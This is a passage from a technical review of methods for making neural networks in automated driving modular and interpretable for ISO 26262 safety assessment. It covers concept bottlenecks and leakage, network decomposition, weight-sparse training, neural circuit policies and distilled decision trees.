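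The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers trained $w$. With binary cross-entropy, pretraining raised the score fivefold even though the traffic-sign network was the same. A low score therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a concept, and developers should try several training methods before concluding that it does. The researchers could set more than half of the entries in $w$ to zero without lowering the score, so the digit did not depend on the whole window of values.

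Schwalbe and Schels tested only the step of finding concepts, and only in a small classifier of very uniform objects. They did not prune or split the network, retrain the parts, or carry out the simplified safety assessment. Their paper is often relevant to ISO 26262 as a proposal, but its evidence does not cover these later steps.

### From traffic signs to pedestrians

In an earlier research proposal, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2019), Schwalbe and Schmid expected readable concepts to let engineers write requirements that a computer can check, and to make the network modular and therefore less complex. The follow-up work on pedestrian detection develops the first of these benefits.

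In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) moved from digits to human body parts and from a small classifier to three standard networks, including the large object detector Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe assessed whether the networks represent similar body parts in similar ways, and whether the representation of a body part stays the same when the person appears larger or smaller in the image. This matters for driving because a network needs to recognise a pedestrian's leg both nearby and at 50 metres.

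Object detectors usually output whole objects such as "person" but not their parts. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022) describes how to attach extra outputs to one layer of a detector, each of which gives every pixel a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs to a concept. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, gives an example of a rule that engineers can then check at each pixel $p$:

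$$\text{isHead}(p)\rightarrow\text{isPerson}(p).$$

Wherever there is a head, there should be a person. Fuzzy logic extends such rules to confidences. One common definition scores "if A then B" as $\min(1,\,1-a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the confidences in A and B. If the head output is 0.9 and the person output is 0.2, the rule scores 0.3, which suggests the detector has missed a pedestrian.

Engineers can run this check without labelling the new images. But a low score may also mean that the head output is wrong, perhaps because the head responded to a round street sign. The detector doesn't use the head output to find people, so the output is not an interface between two modules. Like the optional outputs of PARA-Drive, it gives engineers something to read but doesn't split the network.

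### One module per class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) divided neural network classifiers into one module per class. For example, they split a network that recognises the digits 0 to 9 into ten modules, each used to decide whether an image shows one particular digit.

To make the module for "5", they ran training images of fives through the network and removed the links of neurons that stayed inactive. The remaining network would classify every image as a five, so they restored some links that respond to other digits. They then merged the nine other outputs into a single "not 5". To classify an image, they ran all ten modules and chose the digit whose module gave a positive result. If several modules or none did, they chose the one with the highest confidence.

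Tests of this splitting method used 16 small fully connected networks that classified digits, letters, clothing or Japanese characters. The final version lost only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average, and nine of the 16 sets of modules were at least as accurate as the network they came from.

They also combined modules to solve new tasks without retraining:

| Modules combined | Average accuracy compared with a network trained for the task |
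|---|---|
| Two from the same network | 0.03 points higher |
| One digit and one letter | 5.36 points lower |
| One digit and one Japanese character | 8.28 points lower |
| All ten digits, plus A and B | 8.05 points lower (83.40% against 91.45%) |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. The modules for the digit "1" and the letter "I" told the two apart correctly only 57.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a network trained to do so. Neither module had learned to reject the other's character, because the two characters had never appeared in the same training set.

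Replacement worked better when the new module performed the same task as the old one. In one test, Pan and Rajan trained a network on 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit. Replacing its "5" module with one from another network raised accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%. But when they swapped modules between ordinary networks, accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 percentage points on average.

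*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) extended the method to larger image classifiers. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so deleting a weight for one position deletes it for all. Pan and Rajan instead recorded which positions in each layer's output were inactive for a class, and switched those off. Decomposition lowered accuracy by 1.77 points. Combining modules from different datasets lowered it by 7.63 points, so combining modules that were not trained together remained a problem.

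### Is a module per class a functional unit?

A class module meets part of the standard's definition of a unit. It has a stated function, such as recognising a five, and engineers can test it on its own. They can also replace it, at least within the same task.

The "1" module's specification is incomplete, though, because the module only distinguishes ones from the other nine digits and doesn't recognise ones in general. Its function therefore depends on which other classes the original network learned, and engineers who add a new class have to check every existing module against it. The modules are also coupled through their confidence scores, even though each has a simple yes-or-no output. The module with the highest score determines the label, so a replacement that gives higher scores than the others can change how their images are classified, even if it is no more accurate.

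The larger problem is that the method divides the network by output class instead of by processing step. Every module takes in the whole image and performs every step of recognition. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 50, for example, both contain a zero. A conventional design would have one zero detector that serves both classes, as would a split along the concepts that Schwalbe and Schels looked for. Class modules each contain their own copy, so a fault in detecting zeros must be corrected in every copy.

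Copying also makes the system larger. In the nine cases without accuracy loss, about 34% of a module's links were inactive on average. Ten modules that each keep the other 66% have about 6.6 times as many active links as the original network.

PilotNet has no classes. Engineers could divide its output into "left", "straight" and "right" and make a module for each, but the "left" module would still have to detect the road, estimate its curvature and compute how to steer. A class module is a reasonable unit for testing or replacing one output of a classifier, but it doesn't give an assessor the hierarchy of functions called for in Table 3.

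### Breaking up the weights

The methods above keep or delete whole neurons, links or positions. This fails when two functions use the same weights. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 1), the last matrix contributes nothing, so engineers could remove it without changing the output. For the input (1, −1), they could remove the other matrix. The layer has two separate mechanisms, but every weight is part of both.

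Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition to find a network's mechanisms. The method splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. For each input, the method estimates which components matter most, then trains those few to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks.

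The method would be hard to use on networks much larger than PilotNet. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so splitting PilotNet into 100 components would take about 25 million parameters. The method also works only if researchers choose roughly the right number of active components in advance.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the number of values stored for each part by making it a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. In PilotNet's first fully connected layer, which has 115,200 weights, each part takes only 1,152 + 100 = 1,252 numbers. For each input, a small network predicts the importance $g$ of every part, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same.

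The random numbers are used to test many combinations of removals, which matters because two parts can cancel each other out. If one steers left and the other steers equally far right, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one would turn the car. A method that only removed all the "unimportant" parts together would miss this.

This version was also tested only on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest decomposition so far, of a language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing parts at random, the researchers searched for the combinations of removals that would do the most damage. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which the model needed 205 on average for each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Editing one part by hand changed how the model predicts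 emoticons, which is close to the kind of local repair that modular software allows.

The decomposition is still imprecise. With parts randomly weakened, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations among the supposedly unimportant parts changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 320-step search ruined them (a divergence of 40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, since they can exploit tiny effects that would rarely matter. Even so, an assessor could not accept "only these 205 parts affect this output" as a firm boundary.

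PilotNet is far smaller than this language model, so its size should not be an obstacle. But the method has not yet been applied to vision models, and Alpamayo 1 is about 150 times larger than the language model. Reviewing 10,000 parts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, and reviewers would still have to work out how the parts interact.

### Signs that a split has failed

Average accuracy can miss serious changes caused by splitting a network. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a test that focuses on the 20% of inputs where the original network is closest to choosing a different class, and requires the modules to agree with the original on at least 90% of them. The test also limits the overlap between any two modules to 0.5, where 1 means they are identical, and requires each module to leave out at least 30% of the original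 network.

| Network and method | Disagreement on the closest 20% | Highest overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 text classes, masks trained per class | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 news classes, same method | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| BERT-small, 14 text classes, ordinary pruning | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

In the second row, the modules disagree with the original on about a fifth of the difficult inputs. If they agreed on all the others, the overall disagreement would be only about 4%, which a developer might accept without noticing that it all came from the difficult inputs. In the third row, the modules agree almost perfectly with the original because they are all nearly the same network.

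Pan and Rajan's results show the same conflict between accuracy and separation. One version of their method produced modules with very little overlap in 14 of the 16 networks, but average accuracy in those 14 was about 13%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. In the other two, the modules overlapped by about half, and accuracy was 84% and 96%.

Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, and in every configuration the modules either overlapped too much or behaved differently from the original network. They conclude that language models divide more easily than vision models. One success in two language tasks is weak evidence for that, but the vision results are a bad sign for splitting a camera-based network after training. For PilotNet, which has no classes, a developer could run a similar test on frames where a small change to the image alters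 the steering most, such as those showing worn lane markings or a fork in the road.

A concept may also be readable at the cut without affecting the decision. The derivative along $w$ is a quick check, but it can be wrong. Suppose one neuron outputs the strength of a lane marking plus the brightness of the road, and another outputs only the brightness. The best detector for the marking subtracts the second from the first, so $w=(1,-1)$. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the derivative along $w$ is $1-1=0$, although a stronger marking still raises the sum through the first neuron. Engineers should therefore also edit the marking in the image and check whether the steering changes.

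Retraining can also move the split, because it can rearrange the layer. The direction for "left lane marking" in one release may no longer represent that concept in the next. Engineers can fit a new direction with the same labelled images and compare its score with the old one. If the new score is about as high, they can keep the concept in the interface even though different neurons now represent it, but they have to retest the second module with the new signal.

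Parts found by decomposing the weights are harder to track because nobody chose their meanings in advance. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method eight times as much capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above), which suggests that the method doesn't produce more parts just because it has room for them. But those decompositions were all of the same trained model, and a stable number of parts doesn't mean that the same parts would reappear after retraining. To reuse an earlier assessment, a developer would first have to match the old parts with the new ones, much as with the neurons of retrained copies.

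## Training networks to be modular, sparse or small

A trained network is hard to split mainly because nothing in its training kept the parts separate. Developers who can still choose how to train a network can make one layer output named concepts, reward cohesion and penalise coupling, force most of the weights to zero, or make the part that chooses the steering command small enough for a person to read.

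### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer outputs a value for each of a set of human-named concepts, and the later layers receive only those values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image $x$ into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into the final answer. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, then train each neuron to match its concept's label. With concept embeddings, by contrast, engineers have no guarantee that a finished network has learned the concept.

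PilotNet's last hidden layer would make a convenient bottleneck because it has only ten values. Engineers could cut it to eight and train these to output the lane-marking numbers from the three-module design (three positions and a confidence for each marking). (They would also have to remove any ReLU from this layer, since positions to the right are negative.) The output layer then computes a weighted sum of eight named numbers. If $y_l$ and $y_r$ are the positions of the markings 20 metres ahead, the steering formula for a target in the middle of the lane is

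$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{y_l+y_r}{400},$$

so two weights of 0.0025 and six zeros would be enough. A reviewer could check that in a minute.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two halves:

- **Independent.** Train $g$ on the concept labels and $f$ on the true concepts, separately.
- **Sequential.** Train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- **Joint.** Train both together to minimise $L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count.

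They tested these on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on recognising 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | X-ray grading error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Driving is likely to be more like the bird task, since nobody has a complete list of what a driver responds to.

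A concept bottleneck mostly supports the Table 3 principle of restricted interfaces. It also gives the network a shallow hierarchy, in which one part finds concepts and another uses them. Engineers can test the two parts separately, but the part that finds concepts is still monolithic.

### Leakage

Suppose the drivers who recorded the training data moved left to pass cyclists. None of the eight lane numbers describes a cyclist, but joint training can still reduce the steering error by shifting the reported position of the left marking 0.2 metres too far left whenever a cyclist is on the right. At motorway speed, this shift is enough to move the car about 0.2 metres sideways in a second. The lane position looks accurate, but if an engineer corrects it to the true value, the car stops making room for cyclists.

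Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the training objective, which requires each value to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, one value could encode the whole image. Leakage helps the network whenever the concepts do not fully determine the right answer, which Almudévar and colleagues say is typical of real tasks.

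*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the final answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. In inter-concept leakage, two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do. Information can also reach the decision through a bypass, a route around the concepts.

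A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic version, and 0.002 for an energy-based version. The energy-based version scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An assessor should check whether a model can bypass its concepts in this way before looking at its score.

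High concept accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a neuron detects the concept it is labelled with. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used interpretability methods to check what the concepts depended on, and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A neuron labelled "wing colour" might usually be right because it responds to other features that identify the species. In PilotNet, a lane-marking value might depend partly on the position of the car ahead, and would then be wrong when that car left the lane.

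### Cures for leakage

Independent training is the simplest protection. If $f$ is trained only on true lane positions, it cannot learn to respond to a hidden signal about cyclists. If $g$ is trained only on lane labels, the steering error does not push it to include such a signal. This is much the same as training separate modules, and the bird experiment suggests it may reduce accuracy: 24.0% of birds were misclassified, against 19.9% with joint training.

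Another fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the decision, so that it carries at most one bit. This suits a concept such as "vehicle ahead" but not lane positions. Rounding lane positions to the nearest 10 centimetres would preserve the 0.2-metre shift. Rounding to the nearest metre would mostly remove it, but the car would lose the precision it needs to steer.

Almudévar and colleagues add a term that penalises everything in a concept's value that its label doesn't explain. In simplified form, they minimise

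$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}+\gamma\sum_j\bigl(z_j-t(c_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the value for concept $j$ and $t(c_j)$ is a target that depends only on the label. For a yes-or-no concept the target is 3 or −3. Every image with a vehicle ahead should then produce the same value, which leaves little room for anything else. They also add random noise to the values during training, which drowns out small hidden signals.

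For continuous concepts, the target is three times the label, so the new term is just another squared error against the label. If positions are in metres, the cyclist shift would add $(3\cdot0.2)^2=0.36$ times $\gamma$ to the loss for each cyclist image. Training will still produce the shift if it reduces the steering error by more than that. A developer can raise $\gamma$, but noise and stricter penalties may make the lane positions less useful.

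*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. According to its theoretical argument, if the network describes each image with $d$ numbers that are enough to separate the classes, a single bottleneck can also separate them using roughly $d$ random, meaningless concepts. A tree with $m$ decision points needs about $m$ times as many. So if a single bottleneck has plenty of concepts, good accuracy is no evidence that the concept names mean anything.

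Engineers can also test for leakage by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. In the X-ray and bird experiments, correcting the concepts made the final answers considerably more accurate, as it should. If correcting the lane positions makes PilotNet steer worse, the predicted values contained useful information other than lane position. The test images should include cyclists, parked cars and roadworks, since leakage is most likely where the concept list is incomplete.

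### Concept layers in driving

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) used 643 concepts, each a short description of a traffic scene, in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*. An image-and-text model scored how well each description fitted a camera frame, and a transformer used the scores to predict the steering angle and the gap to the vehicle ahead. On recorded highway drives, the average error for the gap was 0.97 metres, compared with 3.79 metres when the same transformer used ordinary image features. For the steering angle, the error was much higher with the concepts (0.7) than with the image features (0.03).

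These concepts do little to restrict the interface. The transformer also receives the car's recent speeds, steering angles and gaps, which bypass the concepts and are strongly predictive of the next steering angle. The 643 scores may not restrict much either. Each one compares the image's list of numbers with that of a description. If these lists have 512 numbers, like the image features that Echterhoff and colleagues took from the same kind of model, the scores for 643 different descriptions are generally enough to recover nearly everything in the image's list, so the interface would discard very little even though a reviewer could read every label.

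Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put a concept layer in a real car. The car's planner, which had learned from 80 hours of human driving, scores a set of candidate paths and picks the best. They replaced its last layer with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer that uses only the concepts, and froze the earlier layers. The concepts were types of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They trained the new layers so that the classifier matched labelled situations and the scores favoured the paths that the original planner had chosen.

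In simulation, every driving measure stayed within 1% of the original planner's, but the concept classifier's average precision was 23%, so it was usually wrong when it reported a situation. The concept values probably carry extra information about which path is better, because the planner could hardly have driven so well using only what the concept names mean, and all the candidate paths in a scene share the same surroundings. The scores do depend only on the concept values, which is why Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful, but this doesn't make the names accurate.

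Even so, the layer revealed a serious defect. On a closed course, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" value stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. The car would have passed a test of its overall behavior, but the concept layer's output helped trace the failure to the planner.

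### Body parts in a pedestrian detector

With perception networks, the problem is that people can read the output but can't tell why the network produced it. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel builds a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians and also labels their heads, torsos, arms and legs.

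The network describes each small area of the image with a list of features $z$. It also learns one reference list $c_l$ for each body part $l$, and measures the squared distance between the two:

$$\Delta_l=\lVert z-c_l\rVert^2.$$

The network labels an area as a head if the distance between its features and the "head" reference is below a critical value. The training objective contains the usual errors for boxes and body-part labels, plus two terms that organise the features. The clustering term is the average distance between the features of each body part and its reference. The separation term penalises features of other body parts or the background that are within three times the critical distance of that reference, and the penalty grows as they get closer.

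These are the main results on synthetic street images, compared with those of a similar network that labels body parts without reference lists. The first two rows show the miss rate, averaged over several permitted rates of false detections far from any pedestrian.

| Measure | Ordinary features | Reference lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible pedestrians missed, foreground | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Clearly visible pedestrians missed, background | 1.95% | 1.69% |
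| Foreground pedestrians missed, at one false detection per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| Overlap between predicted and true body parts, foreground | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Separation of body parts in the features (1 is perfect) | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The features became much better organised, with almost no loss in detection performance. Whether detection improved depends on the metric, and with a larger base network the foreground miss rate rose slightly, from 3.24% to 3.38%. In Table 3's terms, this improves cohesion, because each region of the feature space now serves one named purpose. After every retraining, engineers can also measure whether heads still lie within the critical distance of the "head" reference.

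An earlier version in the same dissertation used four reference lists for pedestrians without specifying what each should represent. Foreground misses fell from 1.16% to 0.16% on real images, but Feifel could not tell what distinguished the four, so the unnamed lists gave a reviewer little to check.

The body-part network isn't a strict concept bottleneck, because a parallel branch draws the boxes from the same features. The two branches are combined only in a final rule that rejects any box without at least one body part inside it. This rule can remove boxes but not add them, so if the body-part branch clearly labels a head, torso and legs but the other branch draws no box, the car still misses the person. Developers could add a second rule that raises a warning when body parts appear outside every box. A more thorough solution would be to assemble each pedestrian from body parts, which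 Feifel leaves to future work.

The gain in transfer to real streets was larger. For networks trained only on synthetic images, the overlap for foreground body parts in real images was 60.1% with the reference lists and 47.9% without. Further training on unlabelled real images raised it to 66.7% and reduced foreground misses to 3.09%. But an ordinary network trained on labelled real images missed only 0.24%, so well-organised features did not make up for the lack of labelled data.

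### Rewarding cohesion and penalising coupling

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, reward a network for separating into parts, without using concept labels to specify what each part should represent. They attach a small layer to each convolutional layer of an image classifier. For each image, this added layer outputs a mask with one number from 0 to just under 1 for every filter. The network multiplies each filter's output by its number, so a zero switches the filter off.

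They then minimise

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha L_{\text{cohesion}}+\beta L_{\text{coupling}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification error. If a batch of training images contains $N$ classes, with $n_i$ images of class $i$, and $M_i^j$ is the mask for image $j$ of that class, the other two terms are

$$L_{\text{cohesion}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(M_i^j,M_i^k),$$

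$$L_{\text{coupling}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{h<i}\frac{1}{n_hn_i}\sum_{j,k}\cos(M_h^j,M_i^k).$$

The cosine is 1 if two masks point in the same direction and 0 if they have no active filters in common. Suppose a layer has four filters, with the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) for every ship image and (0, 1, 1, 0) for every dog image. The cohesion loss is 0, because images of the same class use the same filters. The coupling loss is 0.5, because each class uses two filters and they share one. Training can reduce the coupling loss by making dog images use the fourth filter instead of the second.

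After training, Qi and colleagues make one module per class by keeping the filters that are active for more than 90% of that class's training images.

| Network and images | Ordinary accuracy | Modular accuracy | Filters kept per module | Overlap between modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 90.86% | 17.3% | 0.18 |
| VGG16, house numbers | 95.84% | 94.74% | 14.2% | 0.22 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.39% | 91.59% | 24.7% | 0.24 |
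| ResNet18, house numbers | 95.84% | 95.95% | 25.9% | 0.31 |

An average accuracy loss of about one percentage point is modest for modules this small. On four other classifiers, Qi and colleagues compared their method with one that splits a network after training. Their modules kept 14.6% of the filters instead of 56.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.13 points instead of 2.89. Training and splitting together took about half as long, so it seems better to train a network for modularity from the start.

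*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) applies similar rewards and adds a third term for compactness. That term reduced the number of weights in the modules by 17.8% and the overlap in weights by 16.5%, while accuracy on tasks built from the modules fell by only 0.2%. Pushing the classes apart more strongly lowered test accuracy.

However, these losses achieve less than their names suggest. An ordinary network also scores high on cohesion by this definition, because it uses most of its filters for every image. Cohesion would be perfect if every filter were always equally active. The cohesion score is therefore informative only alongside the coupling score. Even when both scores are good, a "ship" module still has one output but performs many tasks, like the class modules that Pan and Rajan cut from finished networks.

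The coupling loss also discourages using one function in several places, which is something software engineers want to do. If developers grouped PilotNet's training images into left bends, right bends and straight roads, the loss would penalise the network for using the same lane-marking filters for all three groups. Training might then produce three lane detectors instead of one. A shared lane detector with a clear interface satisfies the Table 3 principle of loose coupling between components.

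A better version for driving would group filters by function and penalise only connections that bypass a planned interface. But developers would first have to specify the functions, so they would again need concept labels or separate modules.

### Forcing most weights to zero

An engineer who wants to know what a PilotNet neuron does has to consider up to 1,152 inputs. Weight-sparse training attacks this problem by leaving each neuron with only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. Their objective is the ordinary prediction error, subject to a limit $K$ on the number of nonzero weights:

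$$\min_w L_{\text{prediction}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le K.$$

Training starts with an ordinary dense model. After every step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and connections, or circuit, that still did the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error on the training data.

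One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text. The models still performed well when Gao and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuits for their tasks, but performance dropped sharply when they disabled only the circuits.

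Another circuit shows how such a design could help an inspector under Part 6, whose job is to find faults by reading the design and then confirm them with a test. The circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. An inspector who understands this can see that the average becomes too small in a long list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

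Weight sparsity only partly achieves restricted interfaces and loose coupling. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. A reviewer who has understood a circuit on one task therefore can't assume that its parts do nothing else. Each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked ones that looked simple.

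A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. Since most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation, a large part of the model can then be understood one weight at a time. An assessor would want this kind of evidence about PilotNet's 252,219 parameters, but the follow-up also studied only language models.

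Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

Sparse training might be practical for a network as small as PilotNet. Keeping one weight in 1,000 would leave it with about 250 weights, fewer than its 396 filters and hidden neurons, so developers would have to make the network much wider first. PilotNet has about 27 million connections and processes 30 images a second. If sparsity increased its computation by the same factor of 100 to 1,000, it would need between 81 billion and 810 billion multiplications a second, which is within reach of a modern driving computer. For Alpamayo 1, with 10 billion parameters, even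 a 100-fold increase would mean about as much computation as a dense model with a trillion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the type of quotation mark, the dense model's prediction changed to match. If this worked for driving, developers could keep the dense network in the car and inspect its sparse counterpart. The results are preliminary, though, and an assessor would need evidence that the two networks agree on dangerous scenes as well as ordinary ones.

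### Nineteen neurons behind a convolutional front end

Developers can also make only the last part of the network readable and leave the rest opaque. Neural circuit policies, which Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced in 2020, are the best-known example for driving. They steer a car with 19 neurons, arranged in a way based on the nervous system of a small worm. Twelve neurons receive features from the camera image, six more combine their signals, and the last one outputs the steering command. Each neuron's activity follows a small differential equation, which gives the controller some memory of recent images.

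The network is trained with essentially the same objective as PilotNet, to match the steering of human drivers. Its readable structure comes entirely from the sparse wiring its designers chose in advance. The network kept a real car in its lane and handled noisy camera images better than larger networks did. The sparse wiring did not obviously reduce performance on this task.

The controller's advantage under Table 3 is its restricted size. At 15 minutes per neuron, a reviewer could go through the controller in under five hours, compared with 99 hours for all of PilotNet. The controller has about 1,000 parameters, while PilotNet's fully connected layers have 120,871.

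But the 19 neurons take their input from a convolutional front end with tens of thousands of parameters, which reduces each image to a few dozen unnamed features. If these features already encode the position of the lane, the controller has little left to compute. The three-module version of PilotNet used no neurons at this stage, only the formula $2y/L^2$. The hard part of lane keeping is finding the lane in rain, shadow or low sun, and the front end does that. A shadow that looks like a lane edge would mislead a controller of 19 neurons as easily as one of 160.

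To measure how the work is divided between the front end and the controller, developers can freeze the front end, replace the controller with a weighted sum of the front end's features, and train only those weights. If the car steers almost as well as before, the front end was doing nearly all the computation for steering, and reviewing the controller reveals little about the safety of the whole system. Much worse steering means that the small controller computes something important and is worth reviewing closely.

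A small controller would be more useful if its inputs came from a concept bottleneck rather than from unnamed features, because reviewers could then understand both the inputs and what the controller does with them. They would still need separate evidence that the front end predicts the concepts correctly.

### Decision trees distilled from a network

A decision tree is easier to read than even a small network. At each step, it compares one input with a threshold and follows one of two branches, until it reaches an action. Trees are hard to train directly for control tasks, so in 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that first trains a neural network and then fits a tree that imitates it.

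Simple imitation has a weakness. A tree that copies the network in 99% of situations may fail in the 1% that matter. VIPER therefore uses the network's own estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well things will turn out after action $a$ in situation $s$. It gives each situation the weight

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the difference between the best and the worst action. On a wide, empty road, a small steering error hardly matters and the weight is low. Next to an oncoming lorry it is high, so the tree has to get that situation right. VIPER then lets the tree act, asks the network what it would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process.

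On the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. For a simplified version of the game, the researchers extracted a much smaller tree and could prove that it would always return the ball. The main advantage of a tree over a network is that such proofs are easier, because each path through the tree is a list of simple comparisons.

A large tree is complex even if each comparison in it is readable. If every comparison has two branches, a tree with 769 nodes has 384 comparisons and a cyclomatic complexity of 385, far above McCabe's usual limit of 10. Engineers could split the tree into smaller functions, but they would have to find a purpose for each one.

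The Pong tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, not the pixels. A tree for PilotNet's raw input would have to test individual pixel values, of which there are 39,600, and a reviewer could learn nothing about the road from a rule such as "pixel 20,311 is brighter than 0.4". A driving tree therefore needs a perception network in front of it, as the 19 neurons do. PilotNet also has no $Q(s,a)$, since it learned only to copy steering angles, so developers would have to train an extra network to estimate the consequences of each action, or weight situations by hand.

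VIPER is better suited to the path-choice module in the three-module design. This module has eight readable inputs and a limited set of choices, so engineers could replace a small learned network with a decision tree. They could then prove, for example, that the target point always lies between the two lane markings, provided the reported markings are correct.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Main principle served | What training adds | Reported cost | Most realistic driving test |
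|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Restricted interfaces | Labels for each concept | None on X-rays, 2.4–6.8 points on birds | Planner in a real car on a closed course |
| Reference lists for body parts | Strong cohesion | Clustering and separation terms | Mixed but small changes in missed pedestrians | Pedestrian detection in street images |
| Modularising while training | Loose coupling between classes | Cohesion and coupling terms | About 1 point of accuracy | None |
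| Sparse weights | Restricted interfaces and loose coupling | A limit on nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation | None |
| Neural circuit policy | Restricted size | Fixed, sparse wiring | No obvious loss in lane keeping | Lane keeping in a real car |
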